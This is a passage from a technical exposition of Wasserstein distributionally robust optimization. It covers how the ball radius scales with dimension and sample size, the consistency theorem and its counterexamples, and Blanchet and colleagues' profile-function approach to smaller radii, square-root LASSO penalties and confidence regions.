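If m = 1, the correction at each scale contributes less as the cubes get smaller, so the coarsest scales dominate and the total is of order 1/√N. If m = 2, every scale contributes the same amount, which adds a factor of log N and explains why the theorem treats this case separately. If m > 2, the finest scale contributes the most. The process can stop when there are about as many small cubes as samples. The cubes then have side N^(−1/m), and the last correction and the rearrangement inside the cubes each contribute about N^(−1/m).

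In high dimensions, the distance between P and P_N comes almost entirely from the small gaps between samples. Errors in coarse features, such as the mean of ξ, contribute very little.

In low dimensions, the radius shrinks more slowly when the order p is higher. Fournier and Guillin's bound has the exponent max{m, 2p}, so at order 2 the radius shrinks no faster than N^(−1/4), even for a single uncertain number. To see why, suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1. With 10,000 samples, the share at 1 is typically off by about 0.005, and that mass must move a distance of 1. The order-1 distance is then about 0.005, but the order-2 distance is √0.005, about 0.07.

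### How slow is N^(−1/m)?

The following table sets all constants to 1 and leaves out the dependence on β, so that only the effect of the dimension remains.

| Dimension m | Radius, N = 1,000 | Radius, N = 1,000,000 | Samples for a radius of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10 billion |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 10^50 |

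In ten dimensions, increasing the sample size from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only reduces the radius from 0.50 to 0.25, because halving it takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as much data. At the 1/√N rate familiar from sample averages, halving the radius would take four times as much data, and the same increase in sample size would reduce it from 0.032 to 0.001. Ten uncertain quantities is a modest number for a portfolio and a tiny one for a machine learning problem.

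High reliability, by contrast, is cheap. With c₁ = 1 and m = 10, going from 95% to 99.95% raises the radius by only 10%. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, make the separation explicit for data in a region of diameter 1:

Prob{ W_1(P, P_N) ≥ E[W_1(P, P_N)] + t } ≤ exp(−2Nt²)

Replacing one sample moves a mass of 1/N over a distance of at most 1, so it changes the Wasserstein distance by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result for functions that depend only slightly on each of many independent inputs, then limits how far the distance is likely to exceed its expected value. A ball whose radius is the expected distance plus 1.22/√N therefore contains P with probability at least 95% in any dimension. For a thousand samples, the added term is 0.039.

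### Could a better proof give a faster rate?

For a proof that needs the ball to contain a general continuous distribution, the answer is no, and a comparison of volumes is enough to show it. Let P be uniform on the cube of side 1 in m dimensions, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. The points within r of a given sample form a cube of side 2r, with volume (2r)^m. The points within r of any of the N samples therefore have total probability at most N(2r)^m, and the remaining mass, at least 1 − N(2r)^m, lies farther than r from every sample. Any transport plan from P to the empirical distribution has to bring this mass to a sample. Adding up the distances over all r gives

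W_1(P, P_N) ≥ ∫ [1 − N(2r)^m] dr = m / (2(m + 1)) · N^(−1/m)

where r runs from 0 to N^(−1/m)/2, the point at which the integrand reaches zero.

In ten dimensions the bound is 0.45 · N^(−1/10), which is 0.23 for a thousand samples and 0.11 for a million. The inequality holds for every training set, so a ball of radius 0.2 around a thousand samples never contains the uniform distribution.

The same reasoning covers any distribution with a density. For some level M, at least three quarters of the mass lies where the density is at most M. If v is the volume of a ball of radius 1, the mass within r of some sample is at most 1/4 + MNvr^m. Setting the second term to 1/4 makes r proportional to N^(−1/m). At least half the mass is then farther than r from every sample, so the distance is at least r/2. The bound applies to every order because a higher order never gives a smaller distance.

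Weed and Bach prove a more general version and trace the idea to work by Richard Dudley in the 1960s. They stress that the bound holds for any distribution on at most N points, random or not, whatever their positions and weights. Centring the ball on a better set of N points instead of P_N would therefore not improve the rate. Fournier and Guillin reach the same rate for the uniform distribution by dividing the cube into about N equal parts and observing that a fixed share of them is likely to contain no sample.

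### Data with fewer effective dimensions

The volume argument applies only when P spreads over all m dimensions, but real data often do not. If three hidden factors determine a hundred measurements, the data lie on a three-dimensional surface in a hundred-dimensional space. Weed and Bach show that the dimension of the surface then determines the rate. Roughly, if the number of balls of diameter δ needed to cover nearly all the mass grows like δ^(−s), with s greater than 2p, then the expected distance of order p falls at least about as fast as N^(−1/s). With s = 3, halving the distance takes about eight times as much data, rather than 2^100 times as much.

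Measurement noise in every coordinate gives P a density in all m dimensions, which eventually brings back the rate N^(−1/m). But the distance falls at the faster rate until N is large enough for the gaps between samples to be as small as the noise. For clustered data, Weed and Bach show that if P lies in K balls of radius Δ, inside a region of diameter 1, the expected order-1 distance is at most 12√(K/N) as long as N ≤ K/(4Δ²). For ten clusters of radius 0.01, this bound holds for up to 25,000 samples, whatever the dimension.

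These results explain why the Wasserstein distance can behave better in practice than the worst case suggests, but they give little help in choosing a radius. In the example with ten clusters, the bound exceeds 1, the diameter of the region, until N reaches 1,440, and it is still 0.24 at 25,000 samples. For data near a three-dimensional surface, the constant in front of N^(−1/3) is about 91, so the bound is uninformative below about 750,000 samples. The fast rate lasts even that long only if the data stay within 0.4% of the diameter from the surface. A decision-maker would also have to know the effective dimension in advance, and a guess that is too low would void the guarantee.

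### What do explicit constants give?

The constants c₁ and c₂ are the other obstacle to using the radius formula. They can be extracted from Fournier and Guillin's proof, but the values are poor. In *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, Fournier (2022) reworked the argument to get explicit constants that are as small as possible, because applied scientists seem to need them. His bounds are on the expected distance, so a user has to add a margin to get a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

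For data in a cube of side 1, with distance again the largest change in any coordinate, Fournier's formula at order 1 and m = 10 gives 1.81 · N^(−1/10). With Weed and Bach's margin for 95% reliability, the radius is 0.95 for a thousand samples and 0.46 for a million. No two points of this cube are more than 1 apart, so a distribution with all its mass at the centre is certain to be within 0.5 of P, and choosing it requires no data. The radius for a thousand samples is larger than this, and the radius for a million is only slightly smaller.

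The bound is larger for Euclidean distance. For data in a ten-dimensional Euclidean ball of diameter 1, Fournier's best constant is 5.73, and the bound exceeds the diameter until N reaches about 38 million.

Fournier checks how loose his constants are by comparing them with a lower bound that holds for large N. At order 1, they are at most 5.6 times too large for the coordinate-wise distance when m ≥ 4, and at most 15.4 times too large for Euclidean distance when m ≥ 8. For the ten-dimensional cube, the volume argument shows that the bound is at most four times too large. Sharper constants could therefore reduce the bound on the expected distance for a thousand samples from 0.91 to 0.23 at best, and they would not change the exponent. Unbounded data add a further factor, which depends on how many moments are finite. In nine dimensions, about six finite moments are needed to keep this factor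 below 2.

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*, a 2026 paper by Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, shows what these constants mean for an actual learning problem. Neural posterior estimation is for scientists who can simulate data from a model but can't write down the probability of the data. They train a neural network on N simulated pairs of parameters and data, and the network returns a probability distribution over the parameters for any new data. These distributions tend to be too narrow when simulations are scarce. Laplante and colleagues counter this by training against the worst case in a Wasserstein ball of order 2, and use the containment argument to prove a guarantee.

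Two Moons is a standard test problem with two parameters and two data values, so m = 4. Fournier's constants give a radius of 8.90 with 1,024 simulations, and still 5.11 with 16,384. With 1,024 simulations, a bootstrap, which estimates the distance between P_N and P by resampling the simulations, gives 0.129. Hold-out validation, which picks the radius that does best on simulations kept out of the training, gives values of order 0.001 with the same number.

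To apply Fournier's bound, Laplante and colleagues treated the data as if they lay in a cube of side 2.24, which contains at least 95% of the probability. No two distributions on this cube can be further apart than its longest diagonal, which is 4.48. A ball of radius 8.90, or even 5.11, therefore contains every distribution on the cube, so the guarantee holds trivially.

Part of the excess comes from converting an expected distance into a probability. Laplante and colleagues used Markov's inequality, which multiplies the radius by √20, or about 4.5, at 95% reliability. Weed and Bach's inequality would give a radius of about 2.2 for 1,024 simulations and 1.2 for 16,384. Both radii are small enough to exclude some distributions, but the larger is still 17 times the bootstrap estimate and about 2,000 times the hold-out value.

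The hold-out value needs some care as well. The search covered radii from 0.001 to 10, so values of order 0.001 lie near its lower end, and an even smaller radius might have done as well on this problem. Laplante and colleagues also say plainly that validation does not ensure the conditions of their theorem. If the bootstrap estimate is roughly right, a ball of radius 0.001 misses the true distribution by a factor of a hundred, yet the networks trained this way had nearly perfect coverage on Two Moons. (Standard training did almost as well there on average, but varied more from run to run.)

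### Containing the truth is more than a certificate needs

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves give three reasons why their radius is too large. First, the constants are loose, so the probability that the ball excludes P is far below the permitted β. Second, the robust cost may still be a valid upper bound even when the ball excludes P. Third, the formula does not depend on the training data, although a radius that adapts to the data would use them more efficiently. In practice, they recommend setting the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation.

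The volume argument shows that the second of these reasons matters most in high dimension, because only addressing it can improve the rate. Better constants leave the rate unchanged, and so does an adaptive radius as long as the ball has to contain P.

The robust certificate can be valid even when the ball does not contain the true distribution P. Consider the ten assets from the beginning, with independent standard normal returns. If distance is the largest change in any single return, the certificate is the lowest sample-average cost among the assets plus the radius ε. The true cost is zero, so the certificate is valid exactly when ε is at least the highest of the ten sample-average returns. With 25 months of data, a radius of 0.51 gives a reliability of 95%. But the normal density is at most (2π)^(−5) in ten dimensions, so by the volume argument every empirical distribution on 25 points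 is at least 0.83 away from P, and a ball of radius 0.51 never contains it.

More data widens the gap. With 2,500 months, a radius of 0.051 is enough for 95% reliability, while containment requires at least 0.52. The radius for reliability has shrunk by a factor of ten, consistent with the 1/√N rate, but the lower bound on the radius for containment has shrunk by a factor of only 1.6.

By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein description of the distance, if the larger ball contains P, its radius limits how far the training average of any function with slope at most 1 can be from its expected value under P. One such function, which the volume argument uses, is the distance from ξ to the nearest training sample. Its average on the training data is zero, but with a thousand samples its expected value under the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube is at least 0.23. A very flexible model might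 have a loss somewhat like this, low at the samples and high in the gaps between them. A portfolio's cost is linear in the returns, so it can't rise in every gap at once.

Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, study the minimisation of a quadratic form xᵀQx over non-negative shares x that sum to 1, where the matrix Q is random. The cost is quadratic in the decision x but linear in Q. They show that the means of all the distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius ε fill exactly a ball of the same radius around the sample mean. The robust certificate is therefore valid whenever the true mean of Q is within ε of the sample mean. This condition is far weaker than requiring the Wasserstein ball to contain the true distribution. For a fixed dimension, the sample mean converges at the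 rate 1/√N if the variances are finite.

The paper's first finite-sample guarantee still requires the ball to contain the true distribution. A symmetric matrix with ten rows has 55 free entries, so halving a radius of order N^(−1/55) would take 2^55 times the data, or about 36 million billion times. Bomze and colleagues note this curse of dimensionality and derive faster rates, which may be insensitive to the dimension, by adding assumptions about the structure of P.

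## What does consistency promise, and when does it fail?

A finite-sample guarantee alone is easy to satisfy. If no cost can exceed 100, then 100 is a valid certificate for every decision at every N, and more data never lowers it. Asymptotic consistency excludes such certificates because it requires J_N to converge to J⋆. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove consistency using the radius from their finite-sample theorem, except that the permitted failure probability β shrinks as N grows.

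### The theorem

Suppose that P has light tails, in the same sense as before. Choose failure probabilities β_N that have a finite sum but shrink slowly enough for the radius ε_N(β_N) to tend to zero. Then, with probability 1 over an endless sequence of training samples:

- J_N converges to J⋆, and J_N ≥ J⋆ for all large enough N, if the cost h(x, ξ) is upper semicontinuous in ξ and satisfies |h(x, ξ)| ≤ L(1 + ‖ξ‖) with the same L for all x and ξ.
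- Every accumulation point of the decisions x_N is an optimal decision, if in addition X is closed and h is lower semicontinuous in x, which means that the cost never jumps down as x moves away from a point.

An accumulation point is a point that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. If X is closed and bounded and only one decision is optimal, x_N converges to it. If several are optimal, x_N may switch between them forever. If X is unbounded, the decisions may have no accumulation point, which makes the second statement vacuously true. Bertsimas and colleagues' version of consistency therefore also requires that an accumulation point exists.

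### The proof

Take β_N = exp(−√N), which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest as a possible choice. These probabilities add up to about 1.67, so on average fewer than two balls in the whole infinite sequence fail to contain P. A count with a finite average is finite with probability 1. This is the Borel-Cantelli lemma, and it doesn't require the failures at different N to be independent. (They are not, because each training set includes the previous one.) So from some N onwards every ball contains P, and then

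J⋆ ≤ E_P[h(x_N, ξ)] ≤ J_N

A constant β of 0.05 would not be enough for this step, because the sum would be infinite and the argument could not rule out infinitely many failures.

Now let Q_N be any distribution in the N-th ball. Once the ball contains P, the triangle inequality gives

W_1(P, Q_N) ≤ W_1(P, P_N) + W_1(P_N, Q_N) ≤ 2ε_N

so nature's choices also converge to P. (One line of the original proof drops the factor 2, which does no harm because the radius tends to zero.)

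We still have to show that J_N does not stay above J⋆. For any δ > 0, some decision x̄ has a true expected cost within δ of J⋆. Since J_N is the lowest robust cost, it can't exceed the robust cost of x̄. If the cost of x̄ has Lipschitz constant M in ξ, its robust cost is at most J⋆ + δ + 2Mε_N. This bound tends to J⋆ + δ as ε_N goes to zero, and δ can be as small as we like.

Many costs have no finite Lipschitz constant. For these, the proof puts a less steep function on top of the cost:

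h_k(ξ) = max over ξ′ of [h(x̄, ξ′) − kL‖ξ − ξ′‖]

This function has Lipschitz constant at most kL, is never below the cost of x̄, and decreases to that cost as k grows. The robust cost of x̄ is then at most E_P[h_k(ξ)] + 2kLε_N. As N grows with k fixed, the second term goes to zero. As k then grows, the first term decreases to the true expected cost of x̄. For example, suppose the cost is 1 when ξ ≥ 5 and 0 otherwise. With L = 1, h_k is a ramp that rises from 0 at 5 − 1/k to 1 at 5. The ramp raises the expected cost by at most the probability that ξ lies strictly between 5 − 1/k and 5, which goes to zero as k grows.

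Since J⋆ ≤ E_P[h(x_N, ξ)] ≤ J_N and J_N converges to J⋆, the true expected cost of x_N also converges to J⋆. Let x⋆ be the limit of a convergent subsequence of the decisions x_N. It belongs to X because X is closed. By lower semicontinuity, h(x⋆, ξ) is at most the limit inferior of h(x_N, ξ) along this subsequence. By Fatou's lemma, the same inequality holds for the expectations, so the expected cost of x⋆ is at most J⋆, and x⋆ is optimal.

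The radius depends on β_N. With β_N = exp(−√N) and m > 2, it shrinks only like N^(−1/(2m)). In ten dimensions, with all constants set to 1, the radius for a million samples is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for a constant β. The choice β_N = 1/N² also has a finite sum and gives 0.35. It is better for heavy-tailed distributions too. With slightly more than four finite moments, the extra radius is about N^(−3/4) β_N^(−1/4), which shrinks like N^(−1/4) for β_N = 1/N² but grows without limit for β_N = exp(−√N).

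Kuhn and colleagues' survey reports a different proof by Gao and colleagues, which uses neither a concentration inequality nor a formula for the radius. The proof shows that J_N converges to J⋆ but does not show whether it does so from above or below.

### Three counterexamples

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call their conditions necessary, meaning that convergence can fail if any one of them is dropped. They give examples for the two conditions on how the cost depends on ξ and the one on how it depends on x.

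The certificate J_N may not converge to the true expected cost if the cost function has a jump. Let ξ take values between 0 and 1, let P put all its mass at 0, and let the cost be 0 at ξ = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The true expected cost is 0. Every training sample is 0, so the empirical distribution equals P. But any Wasserstein ball of positive radius around it also contains a distribution with all its mass slightly above 0, where the cost is 1, so J_N = 1 for every N. This can happen only if P gives positive probability to the point where the cost jumps, as with a product that has no demand on many days. If that probability is zero, raising the cost at the jump makes it upper semicontinuous without changing any true expected cost, and the certificate converges.

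**Quadratic growth at order 1.** Suppose again that P puts all its mass at 0, and let the cost be ξ², so that J⋆ = 0. At order 1 the robust cost of ξ² is infinite at every positive radius, so J_N is infinite for every N. For example, even at a radius of one millionth, the ambiguity set contains a distribution that puts probability 10^(−12) at the value 1,000,000, which adds 1 to the expected cost.

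Optimal decisions can converge to a suboptimal one if the cost jumps up at the limit. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let the cost be 0 for x < 0.5 and 1 for x ≥ 0.5, whatever the value of ξ. The decisions x_N = (N − 1)/(2N), which are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, are all optimal, but they converge to 0.5, where the cost is 1. Sample averaging has the same problem, since the cost does not depend on ξ. The practical harm is small, because only the limit is suboptimal.

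### Quadratic costs at order 2

Consistency holds in the quadratic example when the order is 2. Moving a probability q from 0 to ρ uses qρ² of the budget ε² and raises the expected cost by the same amount. The robust cost is therefore ε², which tends to zero with the radius. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues extend the convergence of the optimal value to every order p, for costs that grow no faster than ‖ξ‖^p.

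The tutorial's statement does not repeat the upper semicontinuity condition, but its growth condition alone is not enough, because the jump example satisfies it at every order and consistency still fails. The statement also requires E_P[exp(‖ξ‖^a)] to be finite for some a > p. At order 2 this excludes the normal distribution, for which the expectation is finite only if a is below 2. This exclusion seems to be a limitation of the proof. For the cost ξ², the robust cost is (s + ε)², where s² is the sample average of ξ². If ξ is standard normal, s² converges to the true expected cost of 1 by the law of large numbers, and so does the robust cost for any radius that tends to zero.

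### The bias of a fixed radius

If the radius stays fixed, the certificate generally does not converge to J⋆. Where the Lipschitz-penalty formula for order 1 is exact, the sample average in it converges to the true expected cost as N grows, while the penalty remains. In the limit the method therefore minimises

E_P[h(x, ξ)] + ε · Lip(h(x, ·))

which is a different problem from the original one.

Suppose two assets have true expected returns of 1 and 0.8 points a month, and a robust investor who wants the highest expected return uses Euclidean distance with a fixed radius of ε = 0.5. The best portfolio holds only the better asset and has an expected cost of −1. Even with unlimited data, the robust investor puts 65% into that asset, at an expected cost of −0.93, and the certificate settles at −0.56. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is too weak to change the portfolio, and the certificate settles at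 −0.9. The newsvendor's order does not depend on the radius when demand is unrestricted, so only the certificate is biased.

In regression with the order-2 Wasserstein distance, a fixed radius can inflate the certificate much more than it worsens the decision. Suppose the response equals the input plus independent noise, and the input and noise each have variance 1, so the true slope is 1. If ε = 0.1 and only the inputs can move, the estimated slope converges to 0.90. The true mean squared error at that slope is 1.01, close to the best possible value of 1, but the certificate converges to 1.20. A fixed radius can still be sensible for someone who expects new data to come from a different distribution, but J⋆ under P is then no longer the target.

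### What convergence leaves open

Consistency gives no rate of convergence. A radius of 1/log log N satisfies the theorem, since it tends to zero and eventually exceeds the radius needed for containment. Yet it is still 0.38 at a million samples and falls to 0.25 only at about 5 × 10^23. Determining the size of the remaining error requires a finite-sample bound or a limit distribution.

Convergence also guarantees nothing at a particular N. For example, a method that ignores its first billion samples and only then starts solving the robust problem is still consistent. The proof shows that all balls contain P from some N onwards, but this N depends on the random data, and nobody can observe whether it has been reached. For the N at hand, the finite-sample theorem guarantees a reliability of at least 1 − β_N.

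Sample averaging is also consistent under standard conditions, such as the case Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite, where X is closed and bounded and the cost is uniformly continuous in x across all ξ. The two methods differ in the direction from which their estimates converge, since J_N is eventually never too low, while the optimiser's curse affects J_SAA at every N.

Without such conditions on X, the robust method can converge where sample averaging doesn't. Let ξ be uniform between 0 and 1, let x be any real number, and let the cost be 1 + sin(xξ). The best decision is about −2.33, with an expected cost of 0.28. But for almost every training set, some very large x brings the cost arbitrarily close to zero at all N samples at once, so J_SAA is 0 for every N. The robust problem rules out such an x, because moving each sample by at most π/|x| raises its cost to 2. The theorem applies here,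 and J_N converges to 0.28.

Consistency is still worth asking for, because some methods with a finite-sample guarantee lack it. Bertsimas and colleagues discuss ambiguity sets that contain all distributions with nearly the same mean and covariance as the data. With suitable tolerances, these sets contain P with high probability at every N, but they never shrink to P alone. If ξ is standard normal and the cost is |ξ|, the true expected cost is 0.80. A distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean and variance, but its expected cost is 1. The certificate converges to 1, so it remains too high even with unlimited data. For costs that are linear or quadratic in ξ, the problem disappears because only the mean and covariance matter.

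Bertsimas and colleagues also give a general test. Under regularity conditions, the certificate and decisions converge for every cost that varies continuously with x if, with probability 1, every sequence of distributions that eventually stays inside the ambiguity sets converges to P. Wasserstein balls with a radius that tends to zero pass this test by the triangle inequality. The jump example shows that some continuity in ξ is needed as well.

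## How small can the radius be in large samples?

A ball that contains the true distribution P gives a valid bound for every cost function at once, which is more than a single decision problem needs. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require only that the ball contain some distribution, not necessarily P, under which the true optimal decision x⋆ would be optimal. A radius of order 1/√N is then enough for any fixed dimension m. However, the resulting guarantee applies to x⋆, not to the out-of-sample cost.

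### The profile function

Call a decision plausible if it is optimal under at least one distribution in the ball. At radius zero, only the sample-average decision is plausible, and more decisions become plausible as the ball grows. The profile function gives the smallest radius at which a decision x becomes plausible:

R_N(x) = min { W_p(P_N, Q) : x minimises the expected cost under Q }

If the cost is smooth and convex in x, and x is not on the boundary of X, the condition on Q is E_Q[∇_x h(x, ξ)] = 0, which is one equation for each component of x.

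The decision x⋆ is plausible at radius ε exactly when R_N(x⋆) ≤ ε. The smallest radius that makes x⋆ plausible with probability 1 − α is therefore the (1 − α)-quantile of R_N(x⋆). Since x⋆ is optimal under P, R_N(x⋆) is at most the distance between P_N and P, and it can be much smaller.

The idea comes from empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988. Owen's method reweights the samples until a given parameter satisfies its equation, whereas Blanchet and colleagues move the samples.

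### Estimating a mean

Suppose that ξ is a single number, the decision x is an estimate of its mean, and the cost is (ξ − x)². Then x is optimal under Q exactly when Q has mean x. Shifting every sample by the gap between x and the sample mean produces such a Q, and every sample moves by the same distance. No cheaper plan exists, because a mean can't move further than the mass does on average. At every order, therefore,

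R_N(x) = |sample mean − x|

If ξ has standard deviation σ, the 95% quantile of this gap at the true mean is about 1.96σ/√N in large samples. With this radius, the plausible estimates are those within 1.96σ/√N of the sample mean, and they form the textbook 95% confidence interval.

The same argument works for a vector ξ, with the norm of the gap in place of its absolute value. For the uniform distribution on the ten-dimensional cube of side 1, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, the 95% radius is 0.026 for a thousand samples and 0.0008 for a million. For the ball to contain the true distribution, the radius would have to be at least 0.23 for a thousand samples and 0.11 for a million, by the volume argument.

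### Why the rate is 1/√N in general

Let g(ξ) be the gradient ∇_x h(x⋆, ξ). Its mean under P is zero because x⋆ is optimal under P. By the central limit theorem, its average over the training samples differs from zero by order 1/√N. To make x⋆ optimal for the samples too, we must move them so that this average becomes zero. Moving sample i by a small Δ_i changes g(ξ_i) by about G_iΔ_i, where G_i is the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to the data. These derivatives do not shrink as N grows, so moves of order 1/√N are enough.

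We only need to correct as many averages as x has components. Making the ball contain P is much harder, because the empirical distribution and P must then nearly agree on the average of every function with slope at most 1. A radius chosen to contain P also ignores the loss function, so Blanchet and colleagues call it pessimistic in their tutorial.

At order 2 with Euclidean distance, finding the cheapest moves is a least-squares problem, and the limit distribution has a simple form:

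N · R_N(x⋆)² → HᵀM⁻¹H

Here M is the expectation of GGᵀ under P, and H is a normal vector with mean zero and the covariance of g(ξ). M must be invertible, because otherwise some part of the gradient would not change when the data move. For other norms and orders, the limit is the value of a maximisation problem that a computer can solve for each draw of H.

This leads to a recipe for the radius:

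1. Compute the sample-average decision and use it in place of the unknown x⋆.
2. Estimate M and the covariance of g from the training samples.
3. Draw H many times, compute HᵀM⁻¹H for each draw, and let η be the (1 − α)-quantile of the results.
4. Set ε = √(η/N).

Blanchet, Murthy and Si (2019), in *Confidence Regions in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation*, prove that the estimated quantile converges to the right one.

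In the earlier regression with a single input, the input and noise have variance 1 and only the inputs can move. Suppose the true slope can now be any number b. For half the squared error, g is minus the product of the noise and the input, and has variance 1. Its derivative with respect to the input is b times the input, minus the noise, with mean square 1 + b². The 95% radius is therefore 1.96/√((1 + b²)N). For b = 1 this is 1.39/√N, or 0.139 with a hundred samples.

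### The square-root LASSO

The LASSO is a regression method for problems with many inputs, or predictors. It penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖β‖₁, which sets many of them exactly to zero. The square-root LASSO minimises

√MSE(β) + λ‖β‖₁

where MSE is the mean squared error on the training data. The coefficient λ is usually chosen by cross-validation, which means fitting the model for many values of λ and comparing the errors on held-out data.

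The 2016 paper proves the equivalence mentioned earlier between this method and robust regression at order 2, with fixed responses and distance measured by the largest change in any predictor. Moving a sample's predictors by a distance t changes its residual by at most t‖β‖₁. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, no distribution in the ball has a root-mean-square residual above √MSE + ε‖β‖₁. Moving each sample in proportion to the size of its residual, in the direction that increases that size most, attains this value. The worst-case mean squared error is the square of this maximum, and squaring does not change which β is best, so λ equals the radius ε at every N. If the responses can also move, ‖β‖₁ + 1 replaces ‖β‖₁, which raises the certificate but does not change the fitted coefficients.

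The profile function now gives a value for λ. The true coefficients are optimal under Q when the residuals are uncorrelated with each of the d predictors. For normal noise, and predictors scaled to have mean square 1, Blanchet and colleagues' bound leads to

λ = ε = 1.66 · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √N

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. In the training data, the average product of the noise and one predictor, divided by the noise's standard deviation, is roughly a standard normal variable divided by √N. The quantile at 1 − α/(2d) makes it unlikely that any of the d averages is larger in absolute value. The factor 1.66 is √(π/(π − 2)), and it comes from a bound that removes the unknown coefficients from the limit. (The 2016 paper prints this constant without the square root, as π/(π − 2) ≈ 2.75, but the theorem behind it implies the root.)

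The penalty depends very weakly on the number of predictors d, because the normal quantile grows only like √(2 log d). With a thousand samples and α = 0.05, the penalty is 0.15 for ten predictors, 0.21 for a thousand and 0.26 for 100,000. For normal noise, the result holds even when log d grows almost as fast as √N, so there can be far more predictors than samples. For other noise, d can grow only like a power of N that depends on how many finite moments the predictors have.

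The formula doesn't involve the noise variance, which is the main practical advantage of the square-root LASSO over the ordinary one. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang had already derived the same penalty, apart from the factor 1.66, by a different argument. Their error bounds also hold for larger penalties, so they apply here.

The formula doesn't need the coefficients, but it gives a larger radius. For the single predictor with slope 1, it gives 3.25/√N, more than twice the exact 1.39/√N. For logistic regression at order 1, a similar bound gives the same expression without the factor 1.66.

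Blanchet and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated data in which only three of the predictors mattered and the noise had variance 100. With 300 predictors and 350 samples, its average test error was 122.6, against 117.3 for cross-validation and 702.7 for ordinary least squares. With 10,000 samples, the penalty had the lowest error, at 106.0, against 112.8 for cross-validation and 107.7 for ordinary least squares. The formula did about as well as cross-validation and requires only one fit.

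### Three regimes for the radius

How does the radius affect the robust decision itself? Near x⋆, the expected cost is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at x⋆. Sampling error tilts the bowl by a random slope of order 1/√N, which moves the lowest point to the sample-average decision. At order 2, robustness adds roughly ε · S(x) to the average cost, where S(x) is the root-mean-square gradient of the cost with respect to the data. This tilts the bowl further, by ε∇S(x⋆). If C is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected cost at x⋆, then

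robust decision ≈ sample-average decision − ε · C⁻¹∇S(x⋆)

The shift is towards decisions whose cost is less sensitive to changes in the data. Sampling error has size 1/√N, so the outcome depends on how ε compares with it. In the 2019 paper, Blanchet and colleagues prove the following for large N:

- If ε shrinks faster than 1/√N, the robust decision has the same limit distribution as the sample-average decision.
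- If ε = c/√N, the limit distribution has the same spread but its centre moves by −c · C⁻¹∇S(x⋆).
- If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, the shift is larger than the sampling error, and the robust decision converges to x⋆ only at the rate of ε.

In the regression with slope 1, the shift is −ε, and the standard error of the estimated slope is 1/√N. The next table gives the shift as a multiple of the standard error.

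| Radius | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| N^(−3/4) | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1.39 · N^(−1/2) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| N^(−1/4) | 10 | 32 |

The last row shows the rate that Fournier and Guillin's bound gives for the ball to contain P in this problem, where m = 2 and the order is 2. With a million samples, the estimated slope would be about 0.97 with a standard error of 0.001.

The shift can also be zero. In mean estimation, the robust cost is (RMSE + ε)², where RMSE is the root-mean-square error, so the sample mean is the robust estimate at every radius ε. These limit theorems do not establish whether the shift lowers the expected cost in other problems.

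Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find the same three regimes for the certificate J_N, at every order above 1. If x⋆ is the only optimal decision and σ_h is the standard deviation of its cost, then at order 2

J_N ≈ J⋆ + σ_h Z/√N + ε · S(x⋆)

where Z is standard normal. (At other orders, a different average of the gradient replaces S.) They point out that a radius chosen to contain P will typically fall in the regime where the last term dominates. In their view, such a radius makes sense only if the decision-maker expects new data to differ from the old by more than ordinary sampling error. That seems right for someone who wants a good estimate of x⋆ or J⋆. It is less compelling for someone who wants a guarantee at a particular N, which none of these theorems provides.

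### Confidence regions for the optimal decision

If the radius comes from the recipe, the set of plausible decisions contains x⋆ with a probability that tends to 1 − α, so it is a confidence region. It always contains the sample-average decision, which is optimal under P_N. It also contains a robust decision, which is less obvious. Blanchet and colleagues prove that the minimum and maximum in the robust problem can trade places without changing its value, so a robust decision is an optimal response to some worst-case distribution. (Strictly, the region has to include limits of decisions that are plausible at slightly larger radii. The 2019 paper has an example with one sample in which no robust decision is optimal under any distribution in the ball itself.)

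In large samples, the region is approximately the sample-average decision plus u/√N, for all vectors u with

(Cu)ᵀM⁻¹(Cu) ≤ η

when distance is Euclidean. With one parameter this is the ordinary confidence interval. In the slope example, it extends 1.96/√N on either side of the least-squares slope, and the robust slope lies 1.39/√N from the centre. With two parameters, the norm determines the shape. Euclidean distance gives an ellipse, while measuring distance by the largest change in any input gives a diamond. A suitably weighted Euclidean distance reproduces the classical ellipse for least squares.

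Blanchet and colleagues checked the coverage on 1,000 simulated datasets of 100 samples each, for regressions with two inputs. Across six settings, their Euclidean region contained the true coefficients in 94.0% to 95.3% of the datasets, close to the 95% target, and the classical ellipse did equally well. Their region also contained the robust estimate every time, whereas the classical ellipse excluded it in 24% of the datasets when the inputs had correlation −0.95 and both coefficients were 0.5.

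That setting also shows how large N may have to be before the shift formula is accurate. The sum of the two inputs hardly varies, so the loss is almost flat in one direction, and C⁻¹ multiplies the shift in that direction by 20. At N = 100, the 95% radius is about 0.196 and the predicted shift is 3.9, while the vector of true coefficients has length 0.71. A penalty on the size of the coefficients would never push them that far past zero. Even with only two parameters, the predicted shift doesn't fall to a tenth of the true vector's length until N is about 300,000.

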